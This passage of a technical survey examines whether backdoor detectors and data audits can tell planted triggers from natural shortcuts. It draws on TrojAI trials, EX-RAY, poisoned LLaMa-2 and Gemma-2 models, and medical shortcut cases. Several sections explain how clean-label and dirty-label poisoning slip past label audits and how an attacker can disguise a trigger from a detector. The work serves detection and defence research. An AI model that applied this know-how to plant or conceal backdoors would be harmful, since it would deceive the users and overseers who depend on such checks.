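Mandal and colleagues chose a feature from the data in advance, which rules out the possibility that a search merely found a weakness in one model. Changing the data and retraining gives stronger evidence about the cause. Suppose a model tends to answer "airplane" when a picture shows autumn leaves. A researcher could remove the airplane pictures with autumn leaves from the training set, train a new model, and see whether the leaves lose their effect. A control model, trained after removing the same number of other airplane pictures, would show whether removing any airplanes has the same result. Yang and colleagues did the reverse in their NICO++ experiments by creating an imbalance in the data. Their design identifies the data as the cause, but only for that imbalance.

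None of the studies above repeated this test with a link found in an untouched dataset. For Chen and colleagues, it would mean changing how often `filename` occurs with the word "file" and retraining CodeBERT. Their removal test changes the trigger but not the training data, so it identifies which part of the name matters but not how the model came to respond to it. Retraining can't test most of Tao and colleagues' patches, because there are no pictures with the patch to remove. The closest substitute would be a comparison with models trained on entirely different photographs of the same classes.

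All of these tests require access to the training data, which people outside the company that made a model often don't have. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words in a prompt raised the rate at which DeepSeek-R1, a language model made in China, wrote insecure code. Outsiders can measure such an effect by giving the model the same programming task with and without the words, but they can't tell whether somebody planted the link or whether it was a side effect of training the model to treat those subjects with caution. The effect is weaker than what a backdoor is supposed to produce, but a planted backdoor can be unreliable too. To find out whether the link was planted, an investigator would need the training examples that contain the sensitive words, a record of who added them and why, and enough computing power to retrain the model without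 them.

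## Trials of whether detectors separate planted from natural triggers

Someone who buys or downloads a model without its training data has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Researchers have built detectors for this situation and tested them on thousands of models. These trials also provide evidence about whether planted and natural triggers are alike inside a model. If they are, a detector built for planted triggers should raise false alarms on clean models with strong natural triggers.

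### How trigger inversion works

*Trigger inversion* reconstructs a possible trigger from a model's behaviour. For a class such as "horse", the detector searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the model classify pictures of everything else as "horse". It repeats the search for every class and compares the sizes of the changes. If nine of ten classes need a patch of about 300 pixels and "horse" needs only 9, the detector reports a backdoor targeting "horse". Tao and colleagues' search for natural triggers used the same kind of optimisation.

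The method assumes something about the trigger's form, which is one of the four kinds of assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues found in existing defences. A planted trigger has to be much smaller than any natural change that leads the model to predict a class, or it won't stand out. The detector's designer must also choose what kind of change to search for. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes searches that work against one attack and fail against another.

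Many of the trials took place in TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In each round from 2020 on, the organisers gave research teams a set of models, typically about half of them backdoored, and the teams' detectors had to pick those out. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, call trigger inversion arguably its most successful approach. They measure success by the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing. The best team using trigger inversion reached at least 91% in 15 of the 17 rounds they list. Detectors can therefore separate most poisoned models from most clean ones. But the organisers didn't choose clean models for having strong shortcuts, so these scores are little evidence of how well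 detectors handle clean models that do have them.

### False alarms from similar classes

In Round 2, the models classified invented traffic signs. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean model from that round with two classes of blue octagon that differ only in the small symbol at the centre. A detector called ABS found a small patch that resembled one class's symbol and made the model assign signs from the other class to that class. ABS and another detector, Neural Cleanse, both reported a backdoor. But the model had correctly learned to distinguish the two classes by their symbols, and a sign with the other class's symbol on it is arguably no longer the same sign.

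Similar classes can cause the same problem in ordinary photographs. A 25-by-25-pixel patch showing the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

A stricter limit on patch size would prevent some false alarms but would also make the detector miss real backdoors. The planted polygon triggers in Round 2 covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When the researchers let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

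### Comparing the trigger with the two classes

EX-RAY is an early attempt to filter out alarms raised by natural triggers. It checks whether a trigger found by another detector uses the same features that normally separate the two classes. If so, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural.

Call the class that the trigger changes *V* and the class it leads to *T*. The method splits the network at a late layer. The first part, *g*, turns a picture into a list of features, and the second part, *h*, turns the list into an answer. A mask *M* gives each feature a value between 0 and 1. For a picture *x*ᵥ from class *V* and a picture *x*ₜ from class *T*, the mask must satisfy two conditions:

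*h*(*M* × *g*(*x*ₜ) + (1 − *M*) × *g*(*x*ᵥ)) = *T*

*h*(*M* × *g*(*x*ᵥ) + (1 − *M*) × *g*(*x*ₜ)) = *V*

Swapping the features in the mask must swap the answers. The method needs both directions because a trigger can work by suppressing features of *V* as well as by adding features of *T*.

An optimisation program finds the smallest such mask twice. *M*₁ comes from clean pictures of the two classes, and *M*₂ from pictures of *V* with and without the trigger. The trigger counts as natural if

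Σ min(*M*₁, *M*₂) > β × min(Σ *M*₁, Σ *M*₂)

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose *M*₁ contains features 2, 3 and 5. If *M*₂ contains features 2 and 3, the overlap is as large as the smaller mask, so the trigger is natural. If *M*₂ contains features 1, 4 and 5, only one feature in three overlaps, and with β at 0.5 the trigger counts as planted. When the masks overlap too little, a further check tests whether each can do the other's job.

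The researchers added EX-RAY to ABS and tested the combination on three TrojAI rounds and some ImageNet models. Some triggers were small patches, such as polygons, and others were photo filters.

| Models | Backdoored | Caught by ABS | Caught with EX-RAY | Clean | False alarms, ABS | False alarms with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 276 | 254 | 198 | 552 | 218 | 19 |
| Round 2, filter | 276 | 260 | 204 | 552 | 293 | 32 |
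| Round 3, polygon | 252 | 235 | 200 | 504 | 208 | 46 |
| Round 3, filter | 252 | 213 | 149 | 504 | 334 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygon | 143 | 137 | 105 | 504 | 355 | 53 |
| Round 4, filter | 361 | 331 | 242 | 504 | 376 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patch | 7 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 7 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 91% of the false alarms in the TrojAI rounds, but it also dismissed 15% to 30% of the backdoors that ABS found. ABS with EX-RAY missed 41% of the Round 3 filter backdoors. The gains in overall accuracy look larger than they are because most models were clean. For Round 4 polygons, accuracy rose from 44% to 86%, but calling every model clean would have been 78% accurate. Still, ABS with EX-RAY came first in Rounds 2 and 4 and second in Round 3 on test models whose status the researchers didn't know.

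Another test used a clean-label attack, the kind of poisoning most like a shortcut. On 17 clean ImageNet models, false alarms fell from 16 to 3, and the combination caught five of the six backdoored models. This is encouraging, but six backdoored models is a small sample.

### When resemblance is the wrong test

EX-RAY measures whether a trigger shares features with the victim or target class, so it can misclassify both planted and natural triggers. In one backdoored TrojAI model, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the target class differed from the victim class mainly in having a red border instead of a white one. Because the trigger shared features with the target class, EX-RAY classified it as natural. In another case, two classes were so similar that an arbitrary small change turned one into the other. That change didn't resemble either class, so EX-RAY failed to reject the false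 alarm.

EX-RAY distinguishes features that belong to the target class from features that don't, which is not the same as distinguishing accidental triggers from planted ones. Suppose a clean model has learned to recognise waterbirds by a photographer's signature. Nobody planted the signature, but it isn't a feature of waterbirds. If the defender's clean comparison pictures lack the signature, EX-RAY would probably classify it as planted. The method seems better suited to ruling out false alarms caused by similar classes than to recognising shortcuts.

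An attacker who controls the training can also target the comparison by training the model so that pictures with the trigger produce internal features like those of the target class. In a test of this method at a strong setting, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The detector caught the model but also flagged 13 of 20 clean ones. The disguise reduced the model's ordinary accuracy to 82%, from 89% at the weakest setting. Someone who can only poison the data couldn't use this method directly.

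A small repair experiment found a difference between the two kinds of trigger. The researchers trained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models to ignore the triggers that the detector had found, then measured how large a new trigger had to be. The average size rose from 19 to 97 in the backdoored models and from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones. The clean models also lost more accuracy, 2.8 percentage points compared with 1.0. This fits the idea that many natural triggers are parts of real classes, which a model can't ignore without becoming worse at its task.

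### Removing the class's own features from the search

Later work makes the comparison during the search for a trigger. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) observe that a backdoored class gets its unusual score from both the trigger and the class's own features, while every other class has only its own features. They use a few clean pictures to find those features, then penalise any candidate trigger that resembles them.

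A linear classifier illustrates the idea. Each class's weights are a combination of its training examples, and the search may only use directions at right angles to all the clean examples. Every clean class then scores zero, while the backdoored class's score still reflects whatever part of the trigger its ordinary examples don't contain. This holds only approximately in real networks. The researchers report better detection on three image datasets, including against an attack designed to defeat the method.

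In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to language models that act as classifiers. They trained a small model on film reviews, having added the phrase "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative ones and relabelled those "positive". They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. After they penalised tokens that moved the model's internal representation towards that of positive reviews, "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th. The full trigger phrase moved the representation slightly away from positive reviews.

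At least in this example, a planted trigger and natural praise produce the same answer through different internal changes. But praise is legitimate evidence in a film review, so this doesn't compare a backdoor with a shortcut. A better test would use a neutral word such as "tomatoes", the natural trigger that Tao and colleagues found, because the penalty might leave it near the top of the list beside a planted word.

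Separating planted from natural triggers remains an open problem. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that its own detector can't distinguish a real backdoor from an "intrinsic" one, and gives the example of a model designed to recognise a backdoor pattern. A detector would flag this model because it gives the same answer whenever the pattern appears, even though that behaviour is intended. To avoid this mistake, a detector that examines only the model would also need information about its task.

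### Clean models that most detectors misjudged

Reese and colleagues looked for natural triggers in clean models that the detectors misjudged. They took each team's best detector and called a clean model a candidate for a "natural vulnerability" if at least half of these detectors got it wrong. In nine of the first twelve rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models were candidates. Rounds 2, 11 and 12 had only one or two.

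They then compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models of the same size. In several rounds the candidates had undergone stronger *adversarial training*, which means training on inputs altered to fool the model. In some rounds a disproportionate number had also been trained on one or two datasets. Half of the 36 candidates in Round 5 had been trained on the same dataset of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. Many candidates also ended training with unusual losses, though some were high and others low.

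None of this shows that the candidates contain natural triggers. They were selected only because the detectors made errors on them, and the patterns didn't appear in every round. The detectors made no such errors on many clean models with the same settings. They may instead have worked badly on grocery reviews. A detector can also react to the training procedure alone. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), two clean models exceeded the alarm threshold by 5% and 6% because the researchers had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

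The link with adversarial training even counts against the natural-trigger explanation. According to *EX-RAY*, IARPA introduced adversarial training in Round 3 to suppress natural triggers, after up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in Round 2 turned out to contain them. If natural triggers were the main cause of the shared errors, strong adversarial training should have made a clean model less likely to be a candidate, and Round 2 should have had many candidates. It had two among 72 clean test models. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the best detectors may already have filtered out natural triggers by Round 2.

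### Patches on traffic signs

For Round 11, where the models again classified traffic signs, Reese and colleagues searched for triggers directly. They optimised patches in the same way on clean and poisoned models, at three sizes, either on the sign or in the background. The small patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as the planted polygons did. The researchers made five attempts at each kind of patch on each model, from different random starting points.

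Large background patches worked consistently on both clean and poisoned models, because a patch that large acts as the main sign in the picture. Small background patches typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. Success rates were broadly similar for clean and poisoned models, except that small and medium patches on the sign succeeded much more often on some poisoned models than on any clean model.

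To explain the exception, the researchers examined the small sign patches that had succeeded more than 80% of the time on poisoned models. Among patches that changed a class for which the organisers had planted a trigger, 73% led to the same wrong class as that trigger. Most of the recovered patches also looked similar to the original, so the search had found the backdoor again. Among patches that changed a class without a planted trigger, 18% led to a wrong class that some planted trigger also used.

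The researchers then removed every patch that shared a starting class or a target class with a planted trigger. Success rates on clean and poisoned models became similar for all patch sizes and positions. Poisoning had apparently added specific weaknesses to these models without making them easier to fool in general. A buyer couldn't repeat this step, though, because it requires knowing which triggers the attacker planted.

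The report's conclusion about strength seems to contain a misprint. It states that no small sign patch with the same starting or target class as a planted trigger succeeded more than 80% of the time, but the 73% figure comes from patches that shared both classes with a planted trigger and did exceed 80%. The sentence fits the rest of the account if a "not" was left out and it refers to patches that did not share a class with a planted trigger. On that reading, natural patches of the planted size succeeded at most 80% of the time, while the organisers had built their triggers to work nearly 100% of the time.

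The content of the patches mattered too. Small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time. Plain black patches sometimes did better, but optimised ones did best. Covering part of the sign therefore doesn't account for most of the effect.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses don't appear to have distorted the competition's results. Round 11 was a poor test of this because only one of its 108 clean models was a candidate. With so few shared errors, the researchers could hardly have found a relationship between strong natural patches and false alarms, even if one exists in other rounds.

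### A score for natural weaknesses

The patches were optimised, so they may have been unrelated to misleading cues in the data. Reese and colleagues therefore also propose a score for naturally occurring features. Their example is a model that identifies buildings in overhead images and has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. The model might then mistake a military base with a soccer field for a school, and an adversary could build a field on a base to cause that mistake.

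The score measures how much more often a model is wrong when a feature *A*, such as cloud cover, has the value *a* instead of *b*, while the correct class *y* stays the same:

P(error | do(*A* = *a*), *Y* = *y*) − P(error | do(*A* = *b*), *Y* = *y*)

Here "do" means changing the feature itself while leaving everything else alone. Nobody can do this to old satellite photographs, so the researchers assume that the features are independent of one another and of the class. Under that assumption they can simply compare error rates in existing photographs. If the model makes *m* errors on *n* photographs with value *a*, and *m*′ errors on *n*′ photographs with value *b*, the score is

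*z* = (*p* − *p*′) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)(1/*n* + 1/*n*′))

where *p* = *m*/*n*, *p*′ = *m*′/*n*′ and *q* = (*m* + *m*′)/(*n* + *n*′). In an invented case, a model makes 40 errors on 400 photographs taken in the morning and 560 on 1,600 taken at other times. The error rates are 10% and 35%, and *z* is about −9.8. A negative score means fewer errors in the first group.

The researchers trained an image classifier on a public collection of over a million satellite photographs, and it was right 67% of the time. They divided the photographs in many ways by hour, month, cloud cover and location, and kept the most extreme score for each class. For military facilities, photographs taken between 8:00 and 9:00 scored −14.3 compared with all others. The formula implies that the model made fewer errors in that hour, so it was weaker during the rest of the day.

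Even across the 288 possible time windows searched, chance would rarely produce a score above 4 or below -4. The cause is less certain, because if the photographs from that hour came mostly from one region, the model might be responding to how bases look there. The researchers call the independence assumption strong. The score also grows with the number of photographs, so a very large score can reflect a modest difference in error rates. It counts errors of every kind, while a backdoor trigger leads to one chosen answer.

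The researchers planned to check whether models with high scores also cause more false alarms, but left this for later work. Their hypothesis that natural weaknesses mislead backdoor detectors is therefore still untested on shortcuts known to come from data.

### A blurred line or a different class

The TrojAI report gives two views of how natural and planted triggers differ. Its executive summary describes shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass, as "blurring the line between a flawed model and a maliciously attacked one". In the technical chapter, the researchers conclude from the patch tests that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack".

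The technical conclusion has more evidence, but that evidence concerns the strength of triggers, and the organisers chose how strong the planted ones were. A real attacker might accept a trigger that works 60% of the time. A detector also has to rely on its own reconstruction of a trigger, which can be weaker than the original. One TrojAI team found that patches on clean object-detection models could succeed more than 50% of the time, while its reconstructions of planted triggers often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. The team also had to use the model's confidence to tell the two apart.

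Detectors that examine a model's parameters provide another kind of evidence that planted backdoors are a separate class from natural triggers. One scored 99% in Round 11 without searching for any trigger, even though the clean models in that round could also be fooled with patches. Planting a backdoor therefore left a trace that those natural weaknesses didn't. But the detector was trained on models that the same organisers had poisoned in the same way, so it may have been detecting their procedure. A version for Round 13, on object detection, scored 52%, barely better than guessing.

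The summary's statement about cows and grass may also be right, but the patch experiments didn't test it, because none of the patches was a shortcut traced to the training data. The two views are compatible if planted triggers are usually stronger than natural ones but the weakest planted triggers overlap in strength with the strongest natural ones.

The report does not compare planted and natural triggers in language models. Its chapter on "natural trojans" in these models examines only planted triggers. It studies a poisoned LLaMa-2 model that gave harmful answers after the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", and compares two poisoned Gemma-2 models with a clean one. Each poisoned Gemma-2 model directed more attention to its own trigger word, "thick" or "seriously", than the other models did. The report presents this as a first step towards a similar analysis of natural triggers.

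## Audits and field cases on whether data-quality controls catch natural shortcuts

A developer who has the training data can search it for misleading cues instead of reconstructing a trigger from the finished model. Developers routinely check data with quality controls such as label audits. If these controls miss natural shortcuts, they will probably miss some poisoned data too. Whether they catch a particular attack depends largely on whether the attacker changed any labels.

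### A marker on 200 scans

Suppose a hospital network collects 10,000 chest scans to train a model that detects a disease, and half of them are positive. One clinic, which treats only confirmed cases, puts a small metal marker in the corner of every scan. Its 200 scans are all positive and correctly labelled. Nobody recorded which scans have the marker.

This dataset passes the usual checks. It has no gaps or duplicates, and the classes are balanced at 5,000 each. An auditor who rereads 500 randomly chosen scans will see about ten with the marker and confirm that their labels are right. The developer sets aside a random fifth of the data for testing. About 40 of those 2,000 scans have the marker and all of them are positive, so a model that predicts "positive" whenever the marker is present gets them all right. Measuring accuracy separately for each group doesn't reveal the shortcut either,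 because the test data contain no negative scans with the marker.

Comparing the marker with the label exposes the link immediately. The formula that Reese and colleagues used to compare two error rates also works for two shares of positive scans. All the marked scans are positive, compared with 4,800 of the other 9,800, or 49%. Half of all the scans are positive, so

*z* = (1 − 0.49) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/200 + 1/9,800)) ≈ 14.3

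Such a value would almost never occur by chance. But the test needs a record of which scans have the marker, and people usually make one only after thinking that markers might be a problem. Ye and colleagues note that the spurious attribute is typically unknown. Text is easier to test, because a program can list every word in a document. To filter poisoned text, He and colleagues use similar scores.

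The test also becomes less useful when the feature is rare. If only ten scans had the marker, all ten would be positive by chance about one time in 1,000. A developer who tested 1,000 harmless features, each present in ten scans, should expect about one false alarm. Yet in several of Yang and colleagues' experiments, ten photographs were enough to measurably increase wrong answers. Models can therefore learn links that are barely distinguishable from chance in a broad search of the data.

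### The same scans after poisoning

An attacker could produce the same dataset with clean-label poisoning, by adding the marker to 200 positive scans and leaving their labels unchanged. Every check would give the same result as before, and an audit of 500 labels would find no errors.

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the marker to 200 negative scans and relabels them "positive". An audit of 500 random labels should find about ten wrong ones, and the chance of finding none is roughly 1 in 30,000. The table compares the two cases.

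| Check | Accidental marker or clean-label poisoning | Dirty-label poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps and duplicates | none | none |
| Share of positive labels | 50% | 52% |
| Wrong labels expected among 500 | 0 | 10 |
| Accuracy on a random test split | looks normal | looks normal |
| *z* for marker against label | 14.3 | 13.7 |

A label audit can still fail against the dirty-label attack. An auditor who checks only 50 labels has a 36% chance of missing all the altered scans. Even an audit of 500 labels would pass the dataset if it allowed up to 3% wrong labels, unless the auditor noticed that the mislabeled scans all had the same marker.

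Controls that miss natural shortcuts should also miss clean-label triggers, since a dataset with a natural shortcut can be identical to one with a planted clean-label trigger. Missing shortcuts is poor evidence about whether the same controls would miss dirty-label triggers, because those come with wrong labels that an auditor can look for. Attackers can avoid a label audit by keeping the labels correct, but in Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, the unperturbed clean-label attacks were much less effective than most of the dirty-label ones.

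### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

The invented marker resembles a real one. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (1.2%) or Indiana University's network (1.0%).

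The researchers took ordinary precautions. They kept all of each patient's NIH and Mount Sinai images in the same part of the data, so a model couldn't score well on the test by recognising someone from training. They checked the software that extracted Mount Sinai's labels from doctors' reports against 122 reports labelled by hand. They stopped training when performance on separate images no longer improved.

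The *AUC* is the chance that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Within each source, it did little or no better than a model trained on that source alone, with an AUC of 0.733 versus 0.750 at NIH and 0.805 versus 0.802 at Mount Sinai.

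Much of the high score on the combined data came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network, trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images.

One clue to an image's source was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the tokens would have left plenty of other clues, such as differences in image processing.

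Ye and colleagues write in their survey that the pneumonia models relied on metal tokens instead of learning the signs of disease. This goes beyond the evidence, because the heat maps that highlighted the tokens came from the network trained to identify hospitals. The pneumonia model also performed much better than chance within each hospital, where knowing the hospital would not have helped.

Zech and colleagues then tested the cause by changing the training data. They trained a new model on each of five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had half its patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the difference in pneumonia rate between the two sources varied.

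| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the model did on images from hospitals it had trained on. The researchers showed this by removing the link between hospital and label from real data and retraining the model, a kind of evidence that the searches for natural triggers lacked. The effect on Indiana is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the uncertainty ranges for those AUCs are wide.

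In the original data, the shortcut didn't clearly make the model worse elsewhere. At Indiana, the jointly trained model had an AUC of 0.815, while the models trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756 respectively, though the jointly trained model's advantage could be chance. The clearer harm was that a developer who looked only at the combined test would have expected an AUC of 0.931.

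Each image came with a record of its hospital, so a table of pneumonia rates by hospital was enough to raise suspicion. Another cue, the department where the X-ray was taken, was harder to anticipate. A network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The researchers had to look through the images to notice that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so even a dataset from a single hospital can contain the same kind of shortcut.

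### COVID-19 and the source of the pictures

Early datasets for detecting COVID-19 often drew their positive and negative examples from entirely separate sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the approach of several published models. They took positive X-rays from a collection of 408 images, many cropped from scientific papers, and negative ones from NIH's collection of 112,120. A model could therefore label every image correctly by recognising its source, a problem the researchers call near worst-case confounding.

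The researchers kept each patient's images together when they split the data, as in the pneumonia study, and the models did well on held-out images. On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance. The researchers expected fewer misleading cues in a second dataset, whose positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region. But models trained on it also did well on their own test images and poorly on the first dataset.

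Poor performance on new data can have other causes, so the researchers tested two. The first was model complexity, but simpler models lost as much performance as the original network. The second was a difference in labeling. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs. Counting only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 didn't close the gap.

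The researchers then used *saliency maps*, which show how much each part of an image influences the model's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, image corners and the position of the shoulders. To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

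This comes close to demonstrating a natural trigger. Unlike Tao and colleagues with their patches, the researchers didn't optimise the marker against the model, and the random patches show that ordinary image damage rarely has such a large effect. The marker's style also differed between the positive and negative training sources, so its origin in the data is clear. But these figures come from one pair of images, so they don't establish how often adding the marker would change the model's answer.

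Joseph Janizek, one of the study's lead researchers, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a model may appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that problems become clear only across many images. In the same account, DeGrave thinks such models are rarely or never used clinically, though several hospitals had deployed at least one of them for unclear purposes.

### Ink around moles

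Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how this ink affects a melanoma-detection network that already had European approval as a medical device. They used three sets of images, each showing 130 moles or melanomas. The ink raised the network's melanoma scores for harmless moles and significantly increased its false alarms. The researchers suggest that ink may have been especially common in the training images of melanomas.

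In this case, approval for the European market hadn't prevented the problem, but a test of one suspected feature exposed it. A test on images from another clinic might have missed it, because doctors there may also mark the moles that worry them most, and ink would then appear more often with melanoma in those images too.

Researchers may know about a cue and still not remove it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites the evidence about ink but keeps marked images in its dataset. The researchers thought the ink was probably less of a problem for them because their images included no harmless moles, though they acknowledged a theoretical risk that doctors outline thicker melanomas more often. Counting the marked images in each class would be an easy test for such a link.

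### Where testing at another hospital falls short

Testing at another hospital gave the first clear sign of a shortcut in the COVID-19 study and an important one in the pneumonia study. Such tests work when a cue is common and its relation to the label changes between hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues warn that these tests miss some cues. In their data, networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in the same way at both the original and new hospitals, a model that uses it will still look accurate.

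In another example from Zech and colleagues, a model meant to diagnose collapsed lungs may learn to detect the chest tube often used to treat them. It could do well at every hospital but fail on patients who haven't been treated yet, who most need a diagnosis.

The test can also miss rare cues. In the invented dataset, 2% of the scans have the marker. If another hospital put the marker on 2% of its patients regardless of disease, and half of those patients were healthy, the shortcut would cause errors on at most 1% of scans. A developer could easily attribute such a small change to ordinary variation.

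The medical cases support the view that ordinary data checks miss natural shortcuts. Testing on another hospital's scans exposed two of these shortcuts, but it would give little protection against a backdoor, because those scans normally won't contain the trigger.

### Explaining a model without knowing what to look for

DeGrave and colleagues examined saliency maps when they already had reason to suspect a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know which cue to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

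They then added the cue to other images and measured its attack success rate. They kept models with a rate above 85% as examples of shortcut learning, and models with a rate below 10% as clean comparisons. Because the researchers planted the cue without changing the labels, the shortcut models also contain clean-label backdoors, so the results are relevant to both problems.

When a hand X-ray had the tag, saliency maps generally highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. The blurred background was much harder to detect, even when the researchers knew about it.

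Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. For these images, the researchers compared maps from shortcut models with maps from clean ones. The similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four mapping methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for the fourth. They conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. But on their scale, values below about 0.4 mean weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. A better reason for their conclusion is that an engineer with only one model can't make this comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

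The maps also gave false alarms: on images with the tag, maps from clean models often highlighted it even though those models hardly used it. A highlighted marker is therefore a reason to test further, for example by swapping markers as DeGrave and colleagues did, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut.

In a separate experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group received a warning that the model might rely on misleading cues, and the other did not. Some participants saw saliency maps. Others saw scores for the influence of named concepts such as stripes, or the training images that had most affected an answer. The table gives the median ratings.

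| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people given both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the shortcut model. Without a warning, saliency maps and concept scores still lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have made some people more cautious. That caution is a weak safeguard if people still recommend the model or can't name the problem.

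*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown cues. It proposes a common scale for comparing different types of explanation. The two positions are compatible if a shortcut leaves traces in explanations that are measurable but hard for people to interpret. The low similarity between Adebayo and colleagues' maps is consistent with this.

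Once someone suspects a particular cue, they can test it more directly. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses an image generator to remove the suspected cue, such as ink around a mole, and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. If the model's answer changes, the cue probably caused it. This test doesn't require interpreting a map, but someone has to name the cue first.

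Data owners can benefit when an unexpected cue is hard to find. *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) proposes deliberately adding shortcuts to published data, in effect poisoning it, to protect it from unwanted use in machine learning. The protection depends on the shortcut staying hidden, because someone who found it could crop or process the images, or collect new ones.

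### Looking for cues nobody has named

A *dataset linter* is a program that scans data for common defects. It can automatically compare labels with any property it can calculate, such as an image's brightness or sharpness. A brightness check might have flagged the inverted X-rays at Mount Sinai. It would probably miss the invented metal marker, because a marker that covers 0.5% of a scan can change the average brightness by at most 0.5% of the full range. Mandal and colleagues' search of ImageNet for patterns linked to labels covers more kinds of features.

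*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) describes shortcut identification as still in its infancy. It notes that saliency maps can explain only shortcuts that occupy a place in the image, such as a tag, and not shortcuts like a scanner's overall contrast. Its own method analyzes the dataset with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Ideally, different numbers represent different features, and an expert can examine the ones that correlate with the label. The expert doesn't need a list of suspected shortcuts in advance. However, the network might not devote a number to a small marker on 2% of scans, because leaving it out would barely affect most of the reconstructions.

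*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) focuses on rare cues. It divides each image into segments and records the average saliency of each segment in a table. An auditor can then look for patterns across many images, which addresses Janizek's concern about judging a model from a handful. The researchers report that the tables revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of images, both in a synthetic dataset based on ImageNet and in BAR, a set of photographs of human actions. The tables still depend on saliency maps, so the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found could carry over.

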